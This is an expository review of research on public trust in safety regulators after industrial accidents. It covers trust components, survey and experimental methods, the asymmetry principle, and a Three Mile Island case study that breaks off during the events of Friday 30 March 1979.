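# Public trust in safety regulators after industrial accidents, and the effects of secrecy and repeated company claims

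## What it means to trust a regulator, and why regulators depend on companies for information

A safety regulator is the public body that sets and enforces safety rules for a hazardous industry and speaks for the state about the industry's risks. The French nuclear authority, for example, says it oversees nuclear safety and radiation protection on behalf of the state (ASNR, 2026). The operator is the company that runs the plant, well or product line. When something goes wrong, the operator usually finds out first and knows the most about it, and the regulator has to tell the public how serious the problem is while still gathering information.

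Research on whether people believe officials about safety risks grew largely out of disputes over nuclear power and later spread to food, chemicals and oil. The central question is whether people stop believing the regulator, as well as the company, when officials withhold what they know or repeat company statements that prove wrong. *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why trust in regulators matters. Citizens who trust a regulator are more likely to comply with its rules, and people can benefit from aircraft, lifts and food only if they are willing to trust them with their lives.

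### The parts of trust

Researchers usually define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. People who trust a regulator are vulnerable mostly because they rely on its word and judgement, as when a family stays in its house because an official said the air was safe. This trust depends on believing that the regulator is competent, candid and independent.

Each can fail on its own, as an invented case shows. A tank at a paint factory leaks solvent into a river upstream of a town. The legal limit for the solvent in drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre, and the true level is 40.

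- An incompetent regulator has no ties to the factory and hides nothing. Its inspectors sample the wrong bank of the river, find 2 micrograms and announce in good faith that the water is safe.
- A regulator without candour measures 40 correctly and owes the factory nothing, but holds the result back over the weekend for fear of a panic.
- A regulator without independence measures 40 and publishes it the same day. It then raises the emergency limit to 50, because the minister wants the factory to stay open.

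Scholars divide trust into different components. The most common set is competence, integrity and benevolence, but benevolence is an awkward standard for an agency whose role is to carry out its duty rather than to be kind. Latusek, Pikos and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen Trust in Regulators*, tested this set on Poland's financial supervisor and, after holding focus groups, proposed replacing benevolence with impartiality, which is close to independence as used here. Renn and Levine, in *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, list five components: competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency and perceived good will. They add that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so people may forgive a source's vested interest if it treats opposing arguments fairly. The exception is persistent inconsistency, which they say prevents trust from developing at all.

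Ordinary people probably don't keep these parts separate. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) asked people about government regulation of five risks and found that answers about competence, care, fairness and openness rose and fell together, forming one general factor. Only scepticism about how officials make risk policy formed a separate factor. This separation allows for what later writers call critical trust, which means relying on a regulator while still wanting its claims checked. The three-part definition is therefore more useful for working out what officials did wrong than for describing how residents think.

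People value honesty, competence and independence when shown them in a list. Lutun (2025), in *Baromètre 2025 La perception des risques par les Français*, reports the French nuclear authority's yearly survey, which 2,135 adults answered online in November 2024. Respondents could name two main qualities of a scientific expert, and 51% chose honesty, 45% technical competence and 41% independence of judgement.

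### Trust, trustworthiness and whom the trust is in

Whether the public trusts a regulator is a separate question from whether the regulator is trustworthy. The townspeople may believe incompetent inspectors and drink the water, or disbelieve an excellent agency and buy bottled water they do not need. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher O'Neill calls the familiar aim of having "more trust" misconceived. The river case shows why one might agree, since if more people trusted the incompetent inspectors, more would drink solvent. In *The quest for trustworthiness* (2009), O'Neill states the harder problem of how people without expertise can judge those who have it. One partial answer is independent verification, a check by people who neither work for the operator nor depend on it for their data.

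People may trust a regulator more than they trust the government or the company it regulates. In Lutun's figures, 63% of respondents considered the nuclear regulator (then called ASN) a trustworthy source of information on nuclear matters, against 50% for EDF, the company that runs the country's reactors, and 21% for the government. On technical competence the figures were 71%, 61% and 29%. An opinion poll that asked only about "the authorities" or "the government" would miss the gap of about forty points between the regulator and the government. The survey should be read with some caution because the regulator publishes it. One result also suggests that people answer such questions loosely, since 62% of respondents said they trusted ASNR, a body that did not yet exist and was to be formed in January 2025 by merging ASN with the state's radiation protection institute.

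*What drives trust in regulatory agencies* describes an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six countries, including politicians, officials, and people from interest groups and regulated companies. Their trust in an agency depended on its performance, not on whether it was national or part of the European Union. These decision-makers see far more of an agency's performance than the public does. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies of ordinary respondents on COVID-19, meat and climate change, in which trust in authorities predicted how people judged a risk but trust in industry did not. The link with trust in authorities appeared only in people who felt they had too little control over the outcome.

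That last condition bears on why trust matters after an accident. The older explanation, from a questionnaire study of 90 students, was that people rely on trust when they feel they know little. In that study, trust in the authorities was associated with judgements of risk only among students who felt that way. Pauer and colleagues repeated the study with 1,070 participants and 33 risks and could not reproduce the pattern. Their exploratory analyses suggested that lack of control matters more than lack of knowledge, though they had not planned those analyses in detail beforehand. That would fit the river town, where residents could not close the valve however much they read about solvents.

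### Why officials rely on the operator

Regulators depend on companies first for measurements. At the paint factory, the company owns the tank gauges, flow meters and alarm logs. It installed and calibrates the equipment and stores the data. The regulator may own a few monitors at the fence or downstream, which can show that something escaped but seldom how much is still inside or whether the leak is getting worse. If the accident has broken the gauges, the best available figure is an estimate, usually made by the company's engineers.

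Regulators also depend on companies for access to the site. The operator controls the gate, the passes and the protective equipment, and after an accident even an inspector with full legal powers may need a company escort to reach the damaged part safely. Access can also be disputed when there has been no accident. Bernalicis, a member of the French National Assembly, asked the government whether EDF had imposed a "blocking" instruction on inspectors arriving at its nuclear plants. The question is an allegation and does not establish what EDF did, but it shows that the operator has power over entry.

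Regulators depend on companies to interpret safety data as well as to supply it. The people who know why a particular valve sticks, or which pipe someone rerouted years ago, work for the operator. A regulator's inspectors cover many sites and know the general design better than the individual plant, so they end up asking the company's engineers what the data mean.

Regulators also depend on companies because independent checks take time. Journalists, mayors and parents want to know within hours whether to leave or stay, but a water sample has to go to a laboratory, and reconstructing the leak may take months. At noon on the first day, the regulator's spokesperson has only the factory's figure. The operator has reasons to want a low figure, though it may sincerely believe the one it gives. The spokesperson can refuse to comment, repeat the figure without its source, or give both the figure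 and its source by saying that the company reports 2 micrograms and that nobody outside the company has checked.

The public would not choose to have regulators depend on companies for information. In Lutun's survey, 36% of respondents wanted a committee of scientific experts to check the effects of a hazardous installation outside the site, 30% chose the public control authorities, and 8% chose the operator.

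### Four ways officials go wrong

Official repetition, the failure closest to the situation just described, occurs when a public body passes on an operator's statement as its own without checking it. For example, a spokesperson says "the level is 2 micrograms" without adding "according to the company". Nobody in the regulator's office has lied, but when the figure turns out to be 40, the public cannot tell whether the officials were unable or unwilling to check it, and may judge them both less competent and less independent.

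A regulator can also adopt company text or data in a formal assessment, such as when it licenses a product or renews a permit. Haste is a much weaker excuse in these cases because the reviews take months or years. Using company data is acceptable in itself, and many licensing systems require applicants to pay for tests that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund. The regulator fails when it presents the company's reasoning or selection of evidence as its own evaluation, because readers then mistake the company's opinion for a second, independent one.

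Officials can give unfounded reassurance without relying on a company statement. For example, a minister might declare a river perfectly safe before anyone has taken a sample, perhaps to protect the fishing trade or to calm people down. The state is then wholly responsible for the error, and officials cannot later claim that the operator misled them.

Finally, officials may withhold what they know, such as an unfavorable measurement, even when everything they say is true. They may also withhold the data, methods, uncertainty and internal dissent that outsiders would need to check an official claim.

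In real accidents these failures tend to occur together, but they have different remedies. More measuring equipment would have helped the spokesperson check the company's figure before repeating it, but it would not have made the regulator release the findings it kept in a drawer.

Two features of institutions make such failures more likely, or at least make people suspect them. One is a dual mandate, where the same public body must both promote an industry and police its safety, as the United States Atomic Energy Commission had to until Congress broke it up in 1974. The other is regulatory capture, where a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, whether through hopes of a later job there, political pressure or years of hearing mainly one side. Anyone can look up a dual mandate in the law, but showing capture requires evidence from the regulator's decisions.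 An agency with a dual mandate can still be strict, and one with a single purpose can be captured. Relying on the operator's gauges doesn't prove capture either, because even an honest regulator would need them from the first day. The appearance of capture still matters, because in the research that Aleksovska and colleagues review, citizens are very sensitive to whether a regulator seems to put business interests before theirs.

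### Measuring trust, and the problem of cause

A one-off poll measures trust on a given day and allows comparison between institutions, such as the French regulator and EDF, but it cannot show change. To measure change, researchers use repeated surveys, which put the same questions to a fresh sample each time. The main hazard is that a change in method can cause a break in the results that looks like a change in opinion. This happened in the French series, which goes back to 1990, when interviews moved from face-to-face to online in 2021. Lutun notes that the switch hardly affected most of the questionnaire but strongly biased answers to the questions on competence and trust, more for some institutions than for others.

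Panel studies follow the same people over time, so they can show who changed. Pauer and colleagues cite one study in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. The accident could not have affected those earlier answers, but another factor, such as a prior liking for nuclear power, could explain both the early trust and the later calm.

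Experiments deal with this by assigning people to groups at random. Aleksovska and colleagues presented a representative sample of 1,568 Danes with regulatory failures in food safety, data protection or finance, and randomly varied whether the agency stayed silent, made an excuse, justified itself, apologized or promised action. Differences in trust between the groups therefore come from the agency's response. Trust was generally lower when the agency stayed silent than when it spoke. The researchers had expected admissions of responsibility to work best, but justifications and promises of action did better, though results varied widely by sector and type of failure. Such experiments cannot reproduce the experience of a real accident, with weeks of headlines and parents worried that their child drank the water.

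Survey questions about trust in regulators are often poor. *Measuring citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2024), a review of recent research and seven large international surveys, found no consistent, high-quality measure of trust in regulators specifically. *Institutional trust, risk and product safety* analysed two waves of official surveys. Of 42 pairs of questions that seemed relevant to trust in the regulator, nine gave statistically significant results and two were strong enough to interpret.

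Even with good questions, polls that show a fall in trust after an accident can't establish why it fell. Suppose trust in the river regulator was 60% before the leak and 40% a month later, after its spokesperson had repeated the false figure. To measure the effect of the repetition, one would need to know the level of trust in a similar town that had the same leak but candid officials. If trust there fell from 60% to 45%, the leak would account for 15 points of the first town's loss and the officials' statements for 5. If it fell only to 58%, the leak would account for 2 points and the statements for 18. Polls from the first town alone can't distinguish between these cases. Some loss of trust would be reasonable even if the spokesperson had said nothing false, because the regulator's job was to prevent the accident, and its failure to do so is evidence about how well it works.

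*Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, examines the method of comparing people who happened to answer a survey just before a sudden event with people who answered just after. The event sets off what they call collateral events, including government statements, opposition attacks and press coverage, so the measured difference combines the effects of these with the effect of the event itself. Studying several events of the same kind helps because the reactions differ from one to the next. The method can also detect effects where there are none. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million trial comparisons, using surveys from 40 countries, for imaginary events. Standard calculations found a false effect more than twice as often as the 5% that researchers conventionally accept.

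*The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) proposes combining the method with panels. For a regulator, the most informative panel would interview people after the accident and again after the official figure was shown to be wrong, because they would already know about the leak by the second interview. Even then, people would be learning both that the officials had been wrong and that the water had been worse than they thought.

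## Experiments on how trust is lost

Psychologists often try to isolate the effect of one piece of news by asking people to imagine it and say how their trust would change. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, used such a study to argue that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which risk researchers call the asymmetry principle. Much of the later work tries to establish when and why the principle holds.

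### Slovic's nuclear plant study

Slovic asked 103 students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 short news items about it. For each item, the students said whether the news would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, then rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. They had to judge each item on its own. The archived data file, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), describes the respondents as available subjects, mostly University of Oregon students, who filled in the questionnaire and mailed it back.

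Some of the items came in matched pairs. When the news was that people living near the plant had worse health than average, 50.0% of respondents rated its effect on trust at 6 or 7, compared with 18.3% when the news was that they had better health than average. The only good item that came close to the bad ones described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down, which 38.4% rated 6 or 7. Slovic pointed out that this would have been an ordinary score for a negative event.

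Percentages at the top of a scale can exaggerate a difference because they ignore everyone who gave a middling answer. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a re-analysis that used all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the ratio is about three to two, much milder than the health items suggest.

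In Eiser and White's chart of the same data, a cover-up by the plant is the fourth most damaging of the 19 bad items, behind falsified records, employees drunk on the job and the lack of an adequate emergency plan. An official lying to the government comes next. Among the 26 good items, finding no evidence that the plant had withheld information ranks third from the bottom, above only obeying the regulations and giving to local charities. The students presumably gave this almost no credit because they thought candour was the least a plant owed them. They gave more credit for outside supervision, ranking a government inspector on the site sixth among the good items.

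Responses from 103 students in Oregon are limited evidence about a town after an accident. The events were imaginary, and the students were predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

The question was also about the plant's managers, not the regulator, and trust in the two need not change together. News that a plant falsified its records makes the managers look dishonest, but its effect on trust in the regulator depends on who discovered the falsification. If a journalist did, the inspectors look incompetent or complicit, but if the inspectors found it themselves, the news might raise trust in them. Slovic's figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much trust a regulator loses when a company misbehaves.

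### Why bad news might weigh more

Slovic gave four reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad events are easier to notice, since an accident or a lie happens on a particular day, whereas a day of safe operation hardly counts as an event. When people notice both kinds, the bad ones affect their trust more. People also find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Finally, distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret whatever they hear about it to fit their distrust.

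Slovic's questionnaire tested only the claim about weight. Every respondent read every item, so how noticeable each event was could not affect the result. If Slovic is right about visibility, the asymmetry should be larger outside the laboratory than the one he measured. For the claim about believable sources, Eiser and White cite an experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich in which people read that a food colouring was either safe or harmful. On average, participants trusted the message of harm more.

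Part of the asymmetry may come from sound reasoning rather than bias. In an invented example, a resident thinks there is an 80% chance that a plant's managers are honest. Inspectors catch honest managers with false records in 1% of years, and dishonest ones in 30%. A clean year, in which inspectors find no false records, should raise the resident's estimate from 80% to 85%. A year in which they do find false records should cut it from 80% to 12%, and it would then take ten clean years in a row to bring the estimate back above 80%. Clean years are weak evidence of honesty because dishonest managers usually have them too. A resident who reasons this way will look as unforgiving as Slovic's students without giving bad news too much weight.

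The principle can't fully explain how trust changes, though. Eiser and White argue that if people gave up on an institution after one mistake, trust would have disappeared very quickly. They cite evidence that trust in public institutions fell steeply from the 1950s to the 1970s, then levelled out, and in some institutions rose again. In Slovic's data, too, the items vary a great deal in their effect on trust, and some of the bad ones did it little harm.

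### What people already thought

Slovic's critics went furthest in developing an idea from his fourth reason, that people interpret events in line with what they already believe. If so, bad news about a nuclear plant may have a strong effect because many people already dislike nuclear power, rather than because the news is bad.

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on how news affects trust, one about the nuclear power industry and one about the food supply industry. Both the type of news and people's initial trust affected the result. People who initially distrusted the industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news, but that alone proves little because they had started with less. Their judgements of the news are better evidence. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people considered bad news more informative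 than good news, and more informative than trusting people considered it. They also judged good news to be less positive than trusting people did, so it did less to help a company with the people it most needed to persuade.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, gave a questionnaire about genetically modified food to 396 people in Britain. Like Slovic, they found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. This extends the finding beyond nuclear power and American students, but it doesn't settle the cause. British opinion was largely against the technology, so bad news also agreed with what many respondents already thought. Studies of only unpopular technologies therefore can't show whether bad news has more effect because it is negative or because it fits people's existing beliefs.

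*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared nuclear power with pharmaceuticals, an industry that people liked better. White and Eiser wrote six good and six bad news items and told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. For nuclear power, bad news again had the larger effect. For pharmaceuticals, good news tended to raise trust by more than bad news lowered it. Eiser and White describe a similar pattern for food additives. Bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked colourings. For vitamins, which most people like, good news tended to have the larger effect.

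These results are the strongest evidence against the asymmetry principle as a general law, because if trust were fragile by nature, trust in a drug company should be fragile too.

Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometres away, but the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. The survey measured support for nuclear power, not trust in its regulators, and the reactor that exploded was in another country. Still, the results suggest that imagined events may change people's answers on paper more than real events change their settled opinions.

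### Single events, policies and admitted mistakes

White and Eiser noticed that Slovic's list mixed two kinds of news. Some items described a single event, such as an accident at a plant in another state. Others described a policy, such as careful selection and training of employees, which gives people information about many occasions. White and Eiser sorted the items into these two groups and compared them, then ran a new study with items written for the purpose. Eiser and White report the figures below, which show the average size of the change in trust, regardless of direction.

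| Nuclear industry | Single events | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data, bad news (maximum 7) | 5.10 | 4.35 |
| Slovic's data, good news (maximum 7) | 2.50 | 3.64 |
| New study, bad news (maximum 3) | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| New study, good news (maximum 3) | 0.83 | 1.69 |

Bad news about single events had about twice the effect of good news in both sets of data, but for policies the gap was smaller in Slovic's data and absent in the new study. The new study was small (its reported statistics imply 36 people), but the re-analysis of Slovic's larger sample showed a similar pattern. The researchers had expected policies to matter more than events because they are better evidence of how an organisation behaves. This was true for good news but not for bad news, and in Slovic's data single bad events did more harm than bad policies. Even in the better-liked pharmaceutical industry, a single bad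 event tended to count for more than a single good one, so some of the asymmetry seems to persist regardless of people's prior attitudes.

Eiser and White conclude that organisations wanting to build trust should publicise good policies rather than good deeds. A regulator might announce, for instance, that it now checks every company figure before releasing it. But the experimenters told participants that a policy existed, and participants believed them. A regulator that has just passed on a false figure has to convince people who have new reason to doubt it.

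The kind of mistake also affects trust. Someone judging whether a situation is dangerous can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Eiser and White took this distinction from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint light or sound is really there. They also considered whether the managers told the public what had happened. In one study, participants read about eight events at a nuclear plant: a correct warning, a false alarm, a missed danger and a correct all-clear, each in an open and a secretive version.

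Whether managers judged a danger correctly had little effect on trust. Trust fell by 0.19 on average after correct judgements and by 0.39 after wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Openness had a clear effect, with trust rising by 0.22 when managers were open and falling by 0.80 when they were not. A false alarm that managers openly reported raised trust by more than a correct warning did. Trust collapsed in only one case, when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. The loss was much smaller when managers admitted in a press statement that they had wrongly ignored corrosion in a tank, which had then leaked poison.

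White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, pooled three experiments and four surveys from two research teams and found support for all three parts of the model: skill at telling danger from safety, a tendency to assume danger when in doubt, and openness with the public. On this evidence, the spokesperson in the river town, who missed a real danger, made the kind of error that damages trust more, and the agency would do far more damage by hiding it. However, each participant judged only single incidents. Eiser and White cite the boy who cried wolf and concede that people may react less favourably to several false alarms in a row.

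They also found that when a particular doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. This loss of trust spread within one profession, so it doesn't show whether a company's error lowers trust in the agency that supervises it. People could reasonably answer that question either way.

### Shared values and past performance

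Another group of researchers thinks the argument over asymmetry has confused trust with confidence. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, reserve the word "trust" for a judgement that someone shares one's values or intentions. They use "confidence" for an expectation based on evidence, such as past performance, or on rules that constrain what someone can do. Either can lead people to cooperate, for example by supporting a policy or buying a product. In this model, trust influences confidence, because people's judgement of performance depends on whether they think the other party shares their values or intentions. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003) set out an earlier version of the model in research on the risks of electromagnetic fields. Trust in a regulator, as defined at the start, includes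 some of both.

The review *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) argues that confidence should be fragile, because it rests on a standard of performance and one clear failure shows that the standard was not met. Trust based on shared values should be resilient, and should rise about as easily as it falls. On this view, Slovic found an asymmetry between losing and gaining trust because he was mostly measuring confidence, and for a technology that much of the public rejected.

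This explanation fits some of Slovic's items better than others. Record-keeping, staff training and emergency drills are matters of performance. But the most damaging items include falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government, which are clearly evidence about the managers' values. If trust based on values were as resilient as the theory predicts, those items should have done less harm than ordinary incompetence. A defender could reply that few of the students felt they shared values with nuclear managers, so there was little trust of that kind to protect. Slovic did not ask the students about shared values, so his data can't settle the question.

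Earle and Siegrist's own experiment instead tested whether fair procedures produce trust. They posted questionnaires to residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland. The questionnaires described how an authority had handled a risk, and varied whether it had followed a fair procedure and whether it had tightened or minimised controls. The American version used one issue that people in earlier tests had considered morally important and one they had not. The Swiss version used a single issue and divided respondents by how important they found it.

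On the morally important issue, the Americans' trust depended on the decision and not on the fairness of the procedure. The decision even affected whether they thought the procedure had been fair. On the unimportant issue, a fair procedure raised trust moderately and the decision had no effect. The main Swiss results were the same. An accident that endangers people's health is likely to be a morally important issue for those who live nearby. If so, a regulator that holds a scrupulous inquiry but reaches a conclusion they find intolerable should not expect the inquiry to earn it much trust.

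### Where the theories disagree

The theories are easiest to tell apart in a single case. Suppose the river town's regulator repeats the factory's false figure as its own, and a newspaper then reveals that the figure is false. The asymmetry principle predicts a sharp fall in trust that takes years of good conduct to reverse. The theory of prior attitudes predicts that residents who already trusted the agency will blame the error on bad luck or the factory, while those who never trusted it will take the error as proof that they were right. Trust should therefore hold up fairly well in the first group, where the asymmetry principle would predict the steepest drop.

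Under Earle and Siegrist's distinction, the outcome depends on how people explain the error. If residents think the factory deceived the agency as well as them, they will lose confidence in the agency's figures but may still believe it is on their side. Better instruments and a run of accurate reports could then restore their confidence. If they conclude that the agency was protecting the factory, better instruments won't help much, because residents doubt whose interests the agency serves rather than its ability to measure the river.

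These accounts overlap more than the literature sometimes implies. Slovic himself wrote that initial trust affects how people interpret events, and Eiser and White accept that bad news generally carries more weight than good news. Researchers still dispute how much of this asymmetry remains after controlling for prior attitudes. Evidence from pharmaceuticals suggests that a fair amount remains for single, well-defined incidents and little or none for policies. Exposing a false official statement would count as an incident.

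### Experiments on regulators and on the source of a claim

Nearly all of these studies were about companies and their managers. *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* (Rimkutė and Mazepus, 2025) is about a real regulatory body, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks. The researchers gave 1,476 Dutch adults a short text saying that reviews had warned that glyphosate, a weedkiller, might cause cancer, and that EFSA had evaluated the evidence and concluded that it does not. Some participants also read that EFSA had an excellent record of working quickly, following the law and serving citizens. Others read that it had a bad record on all three, and the rest read nothing about its record. The researchers had invented both records, and told participants so at the end.

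The experiment measured how legitimate people considered the agency, which is close to trust but not identical to it. A bad record lowered the average score by 1.16 points, from 4.38 to 3.23. A good record raised it by 0.12, too little to distinguish from no effect. Slovic found the same asymmetry for a nuclear plant's managers, but this experiment found it for a regulator, using random assignment and a broad sample of adults instead of students. People probably assume that a public agency obeys the law, so they learn something new only when told that it doesn't. The asymmetry may therefore not reflect any special weight given to bad news.

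Rimkutė and Mazepus also gave half the participants a description of EFSA's scientific standards. It mentioned independent experts, more than 200 studies that met international laboratory standards, and a systematic method for weighing them. The description raised the score by 0.72, and it helped most when the agency's record was bad, lifting the average from 2.74 to 3.72. That made up for much of the damage to the agency's reputation, but the average was still below the 4.03 among people who had read about neither the standards nor the record.

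This experiment does not quite test independent verification. The description given to participants combined the independent experts with the studies and the method, so the experts' contribution to the result is unknown. It also left out who had carried out or paid for the 200 studies, so participants couldn't tell whether the agency was relying on the company's data despite having independent experts.

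Other recent experiments on regulators vary different factors. The Danish experiment described earlier varied what an agency said after it had failed, not where its information came from. The US Environmental Protection Agency defended spraying citrus crops with antibiotics in similar terms under both President Trump and President Biden, so Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2024) could describe the same scientific position to 5,566 people while varying which administration was in charge. They argue that people trust regulation less when they see the opposing party overseeing it. *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (2025) argues that agencies gain legitimacy by resisting political pressure and lose it by giving in. Pressure from a company may work in a similar way, but that is a guess.

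Regulators are often set up to be independent of politics on the theory that this makes their decisions believable. In *Independent agencies, credible policies*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied organisations that deal with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). They expected a decision's credibility to depend also on whether it matched what those organisations already believed and wanted. If that is right, an independent check would persuade people mainly when it gave the result they hoped for.

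Very few experiments vary whether an official safety claim rests on the company's word or on an independent check, and none of the experiments described here does. Researchers have compared universities with companies as sources of research on genetically modified food, and people trust the universities more, but neither is a regulator vouching for a claim. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the wider field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and found that most studies rely on surveys rather than experiments.

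The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could tell three groups that the river contains 2 micrograms of solvent, attributing the figure to the agency's own finding for one group, to the factory, unchecked by the agency, for another, and to an outside laboratory for the third. All three would then learn that the true level was 40 and rate the agency and the factory separately. Comparing the first two groups' ratings of the agency would show how much official repetition reduces trust in it, since the leak and the size of the error would be the same. Asking everyone beforehand how much they trusted the agency would show whether this loss occurs mainly among people who had trusted it or people who never had.

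## Three Mile Island, 1979: officials repeat the company and then correct it

At Three Mile Island, real officials were in the same position as the river town's spokesperson. The nuclear plant is on a river island about ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania's capital. Before dawn on Wednesday 28 March 1979, one of its two reactors began to lose cooling water. The operator, Metropolitan Edison, assured state officials that it had the plant under control. The officials repeated this assurance in the morning and retracted part of it in the afternoon.

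The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was four years old. Congress had created it to take over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission and end that body's dual mandate. State officials had no authority over the reactor, but the governor had to decide whether to evacuate people nearby.

### The first day

James Higgins, an NRC reactor inspector, told reporters that night how the accident unfolded (transcript in Governor's Press Office, *Press Conference, Lieutenant Governor William W. Scranton, 3d*, 1979). Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the rising pressure and apparently stuck open. Water and steam escaped through it into a tank, burst the tank's safety disk and spilled into the reactor building. Automatic pumps then moved the contaminated water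 into an auxiliary building, whose ventilation system carried some radioactivity outside.

Higgins did not know how much damage the loss of water had done. The fuel had overheated, and about half the core had melted. Nobody saw the inside of the reactor until July 1982, when workers lowered a small television camera into it, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, a timeline that links to the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

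Lieutenant Governor William Scranton gave the state's first press conference at about eleven in the morning. He repeated Metropolitan Edison's assurances that everything was under control and that there was no danger to public health, and he told reporters that the information came from the company. Before the press conference ended, a state nuclear engineer cast doubt on this account by telling reporters that radioactivity had been detected outside the plant.

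From about 11 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. the plant discharged steam containing detectable radioactivity. At 4:30 p.m. Scranton gave a second statement, which the chronology reproduces. He said the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe" and that the company had given reporters and the state conflicting information. He disclosed the steam release and said officials were still working out how much radioactivity had escaped.

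Scranton issued his correction within a working day, identified the source of the bad information, and admitted what the state did not yet know. The correction also served as an excuse, since it blamed the company and left out the state's own decision to repeat an unchecked assurance. Scranton also kept the most important part of the morning's message, saying he still believed there was no danger to public health while announcing that the tests were unfinished.

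At 10 p.m. Scranton appeared again, this time with two NRC staff and a member of the federal Department of Energy's emergency team. The NRC had reached the site by about ten that morning, so reporters were now hearing from people who had spent most of the day at the plant and did not work for the company. Their answers about radiation were based partly on their own measurements. The Department of Energy had two teams in vehicles and a helicopter with monitoring equipment, which had followed a plume for about 16 miles. Charles Gallina, an NRC investigator, said the highest reading on the site was 70 millirems an hour, at the north gate, and that readings off the site were below 1.

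The inspectors were badly wrong about the reactor itself. Gallina told reporters that it was stable and mechanically sound, and that there appeared to be "no significant core damage". He said the water chemistry pointed to some damaged fuel, but he thought the damage was not severe. When reporters asked about human error, he said the NRC had found no sign of it, though a detailed investigation had not begun. Seven months later, the presidential commission on the accident named human error as one of the causes.

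As at the paint factory, outsiders could measure what had escaped, but the inspectors probably relied on the company's instruments and staff to judge the state of the core. Their presence made that judgement sound independent, even though much of the information behind it came from the company. It was harder for a listener in Harrisburg to discount than Scranton's morning statement, because Scranton had named the company as his source.

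### Whether the company lied

President Carter appointed the commission, whose staff included a task force on the public's right to information. The task force concluded that poor planning and self-deception explained more of the misinformation than deliberate lying did. In one of its examples, company staff denied releases of radioactivity that their own president had already confirmed. In a planned cover-up, the staff and the president would presumably have told the same story.

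The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that neither Metropolitan Edison nor the NRC had specific plans for informing the public during an accident. Official sources were often confused or ignorant of the facts, and Metropolitan Edison was slow to confirm pessimistic news. Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, chose not to comment in the first days, even when its officials believed that others were giving out misinformation. The commissioners also noted that before the accident Metropolitan Edison had insisted that the plant was safe overall, yet had reported its difficulties with the new reactor in weekly press releases. Local journalists did not pursue these reports and often did not understand them, so the facts were public but nobody had explained them in a way residents could use.

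Congressional investigators judged the company more harshly. Meyers (1981), in *Reporting Of Information Concerning The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a report for a committee of the House of Representatives, examined what the plant's managers told officials on the first day. The chronology quotes the conclusion that the managers held back information they understood to be relevant to how serious the accident was. Their statements gave the impression that it was "substantially less severe" than they believed it to be, which goes beyond self-deception.

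Both findings can be right because they concern different people. A press officer who denies a release may have heard nothing from the control room, while a manager who tells the state that all is well may have seen the readings. The task force's explanation is more convincing for the company's press office than for the managers who briefed officials, and the managers' account determined what Scranton and the NRC could say.

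The NRC investigated the same question and cleared the company of withholding information. In December 1984 David Gamble, a former NRC investigator, testified that the inquiry was deliberately incomplete and inaccurate and that the facts did not support its conclusion. This is one insider's accusation, but Gamble was questioning the NRC's honesty, whereas the events of the first day had mostly raised doubts about what the NRC knew.

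### Friday's contradictions and a single spokesman

The worst confusion came on Friday 30 March, and this time federal officials caused it. That morning the plant released radioactive gas, and a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above it. By coincidence, NRC headquarters staff had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground outside the site. They told the state's emergency agency that they recommended an evacuation, without finding out where the helicopter had taken its reading. State radiation experts objected. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told Governor Richard Thornburgh that no evacuation was necessary, and Thornburgh advised people within ten miles to stay indoors.

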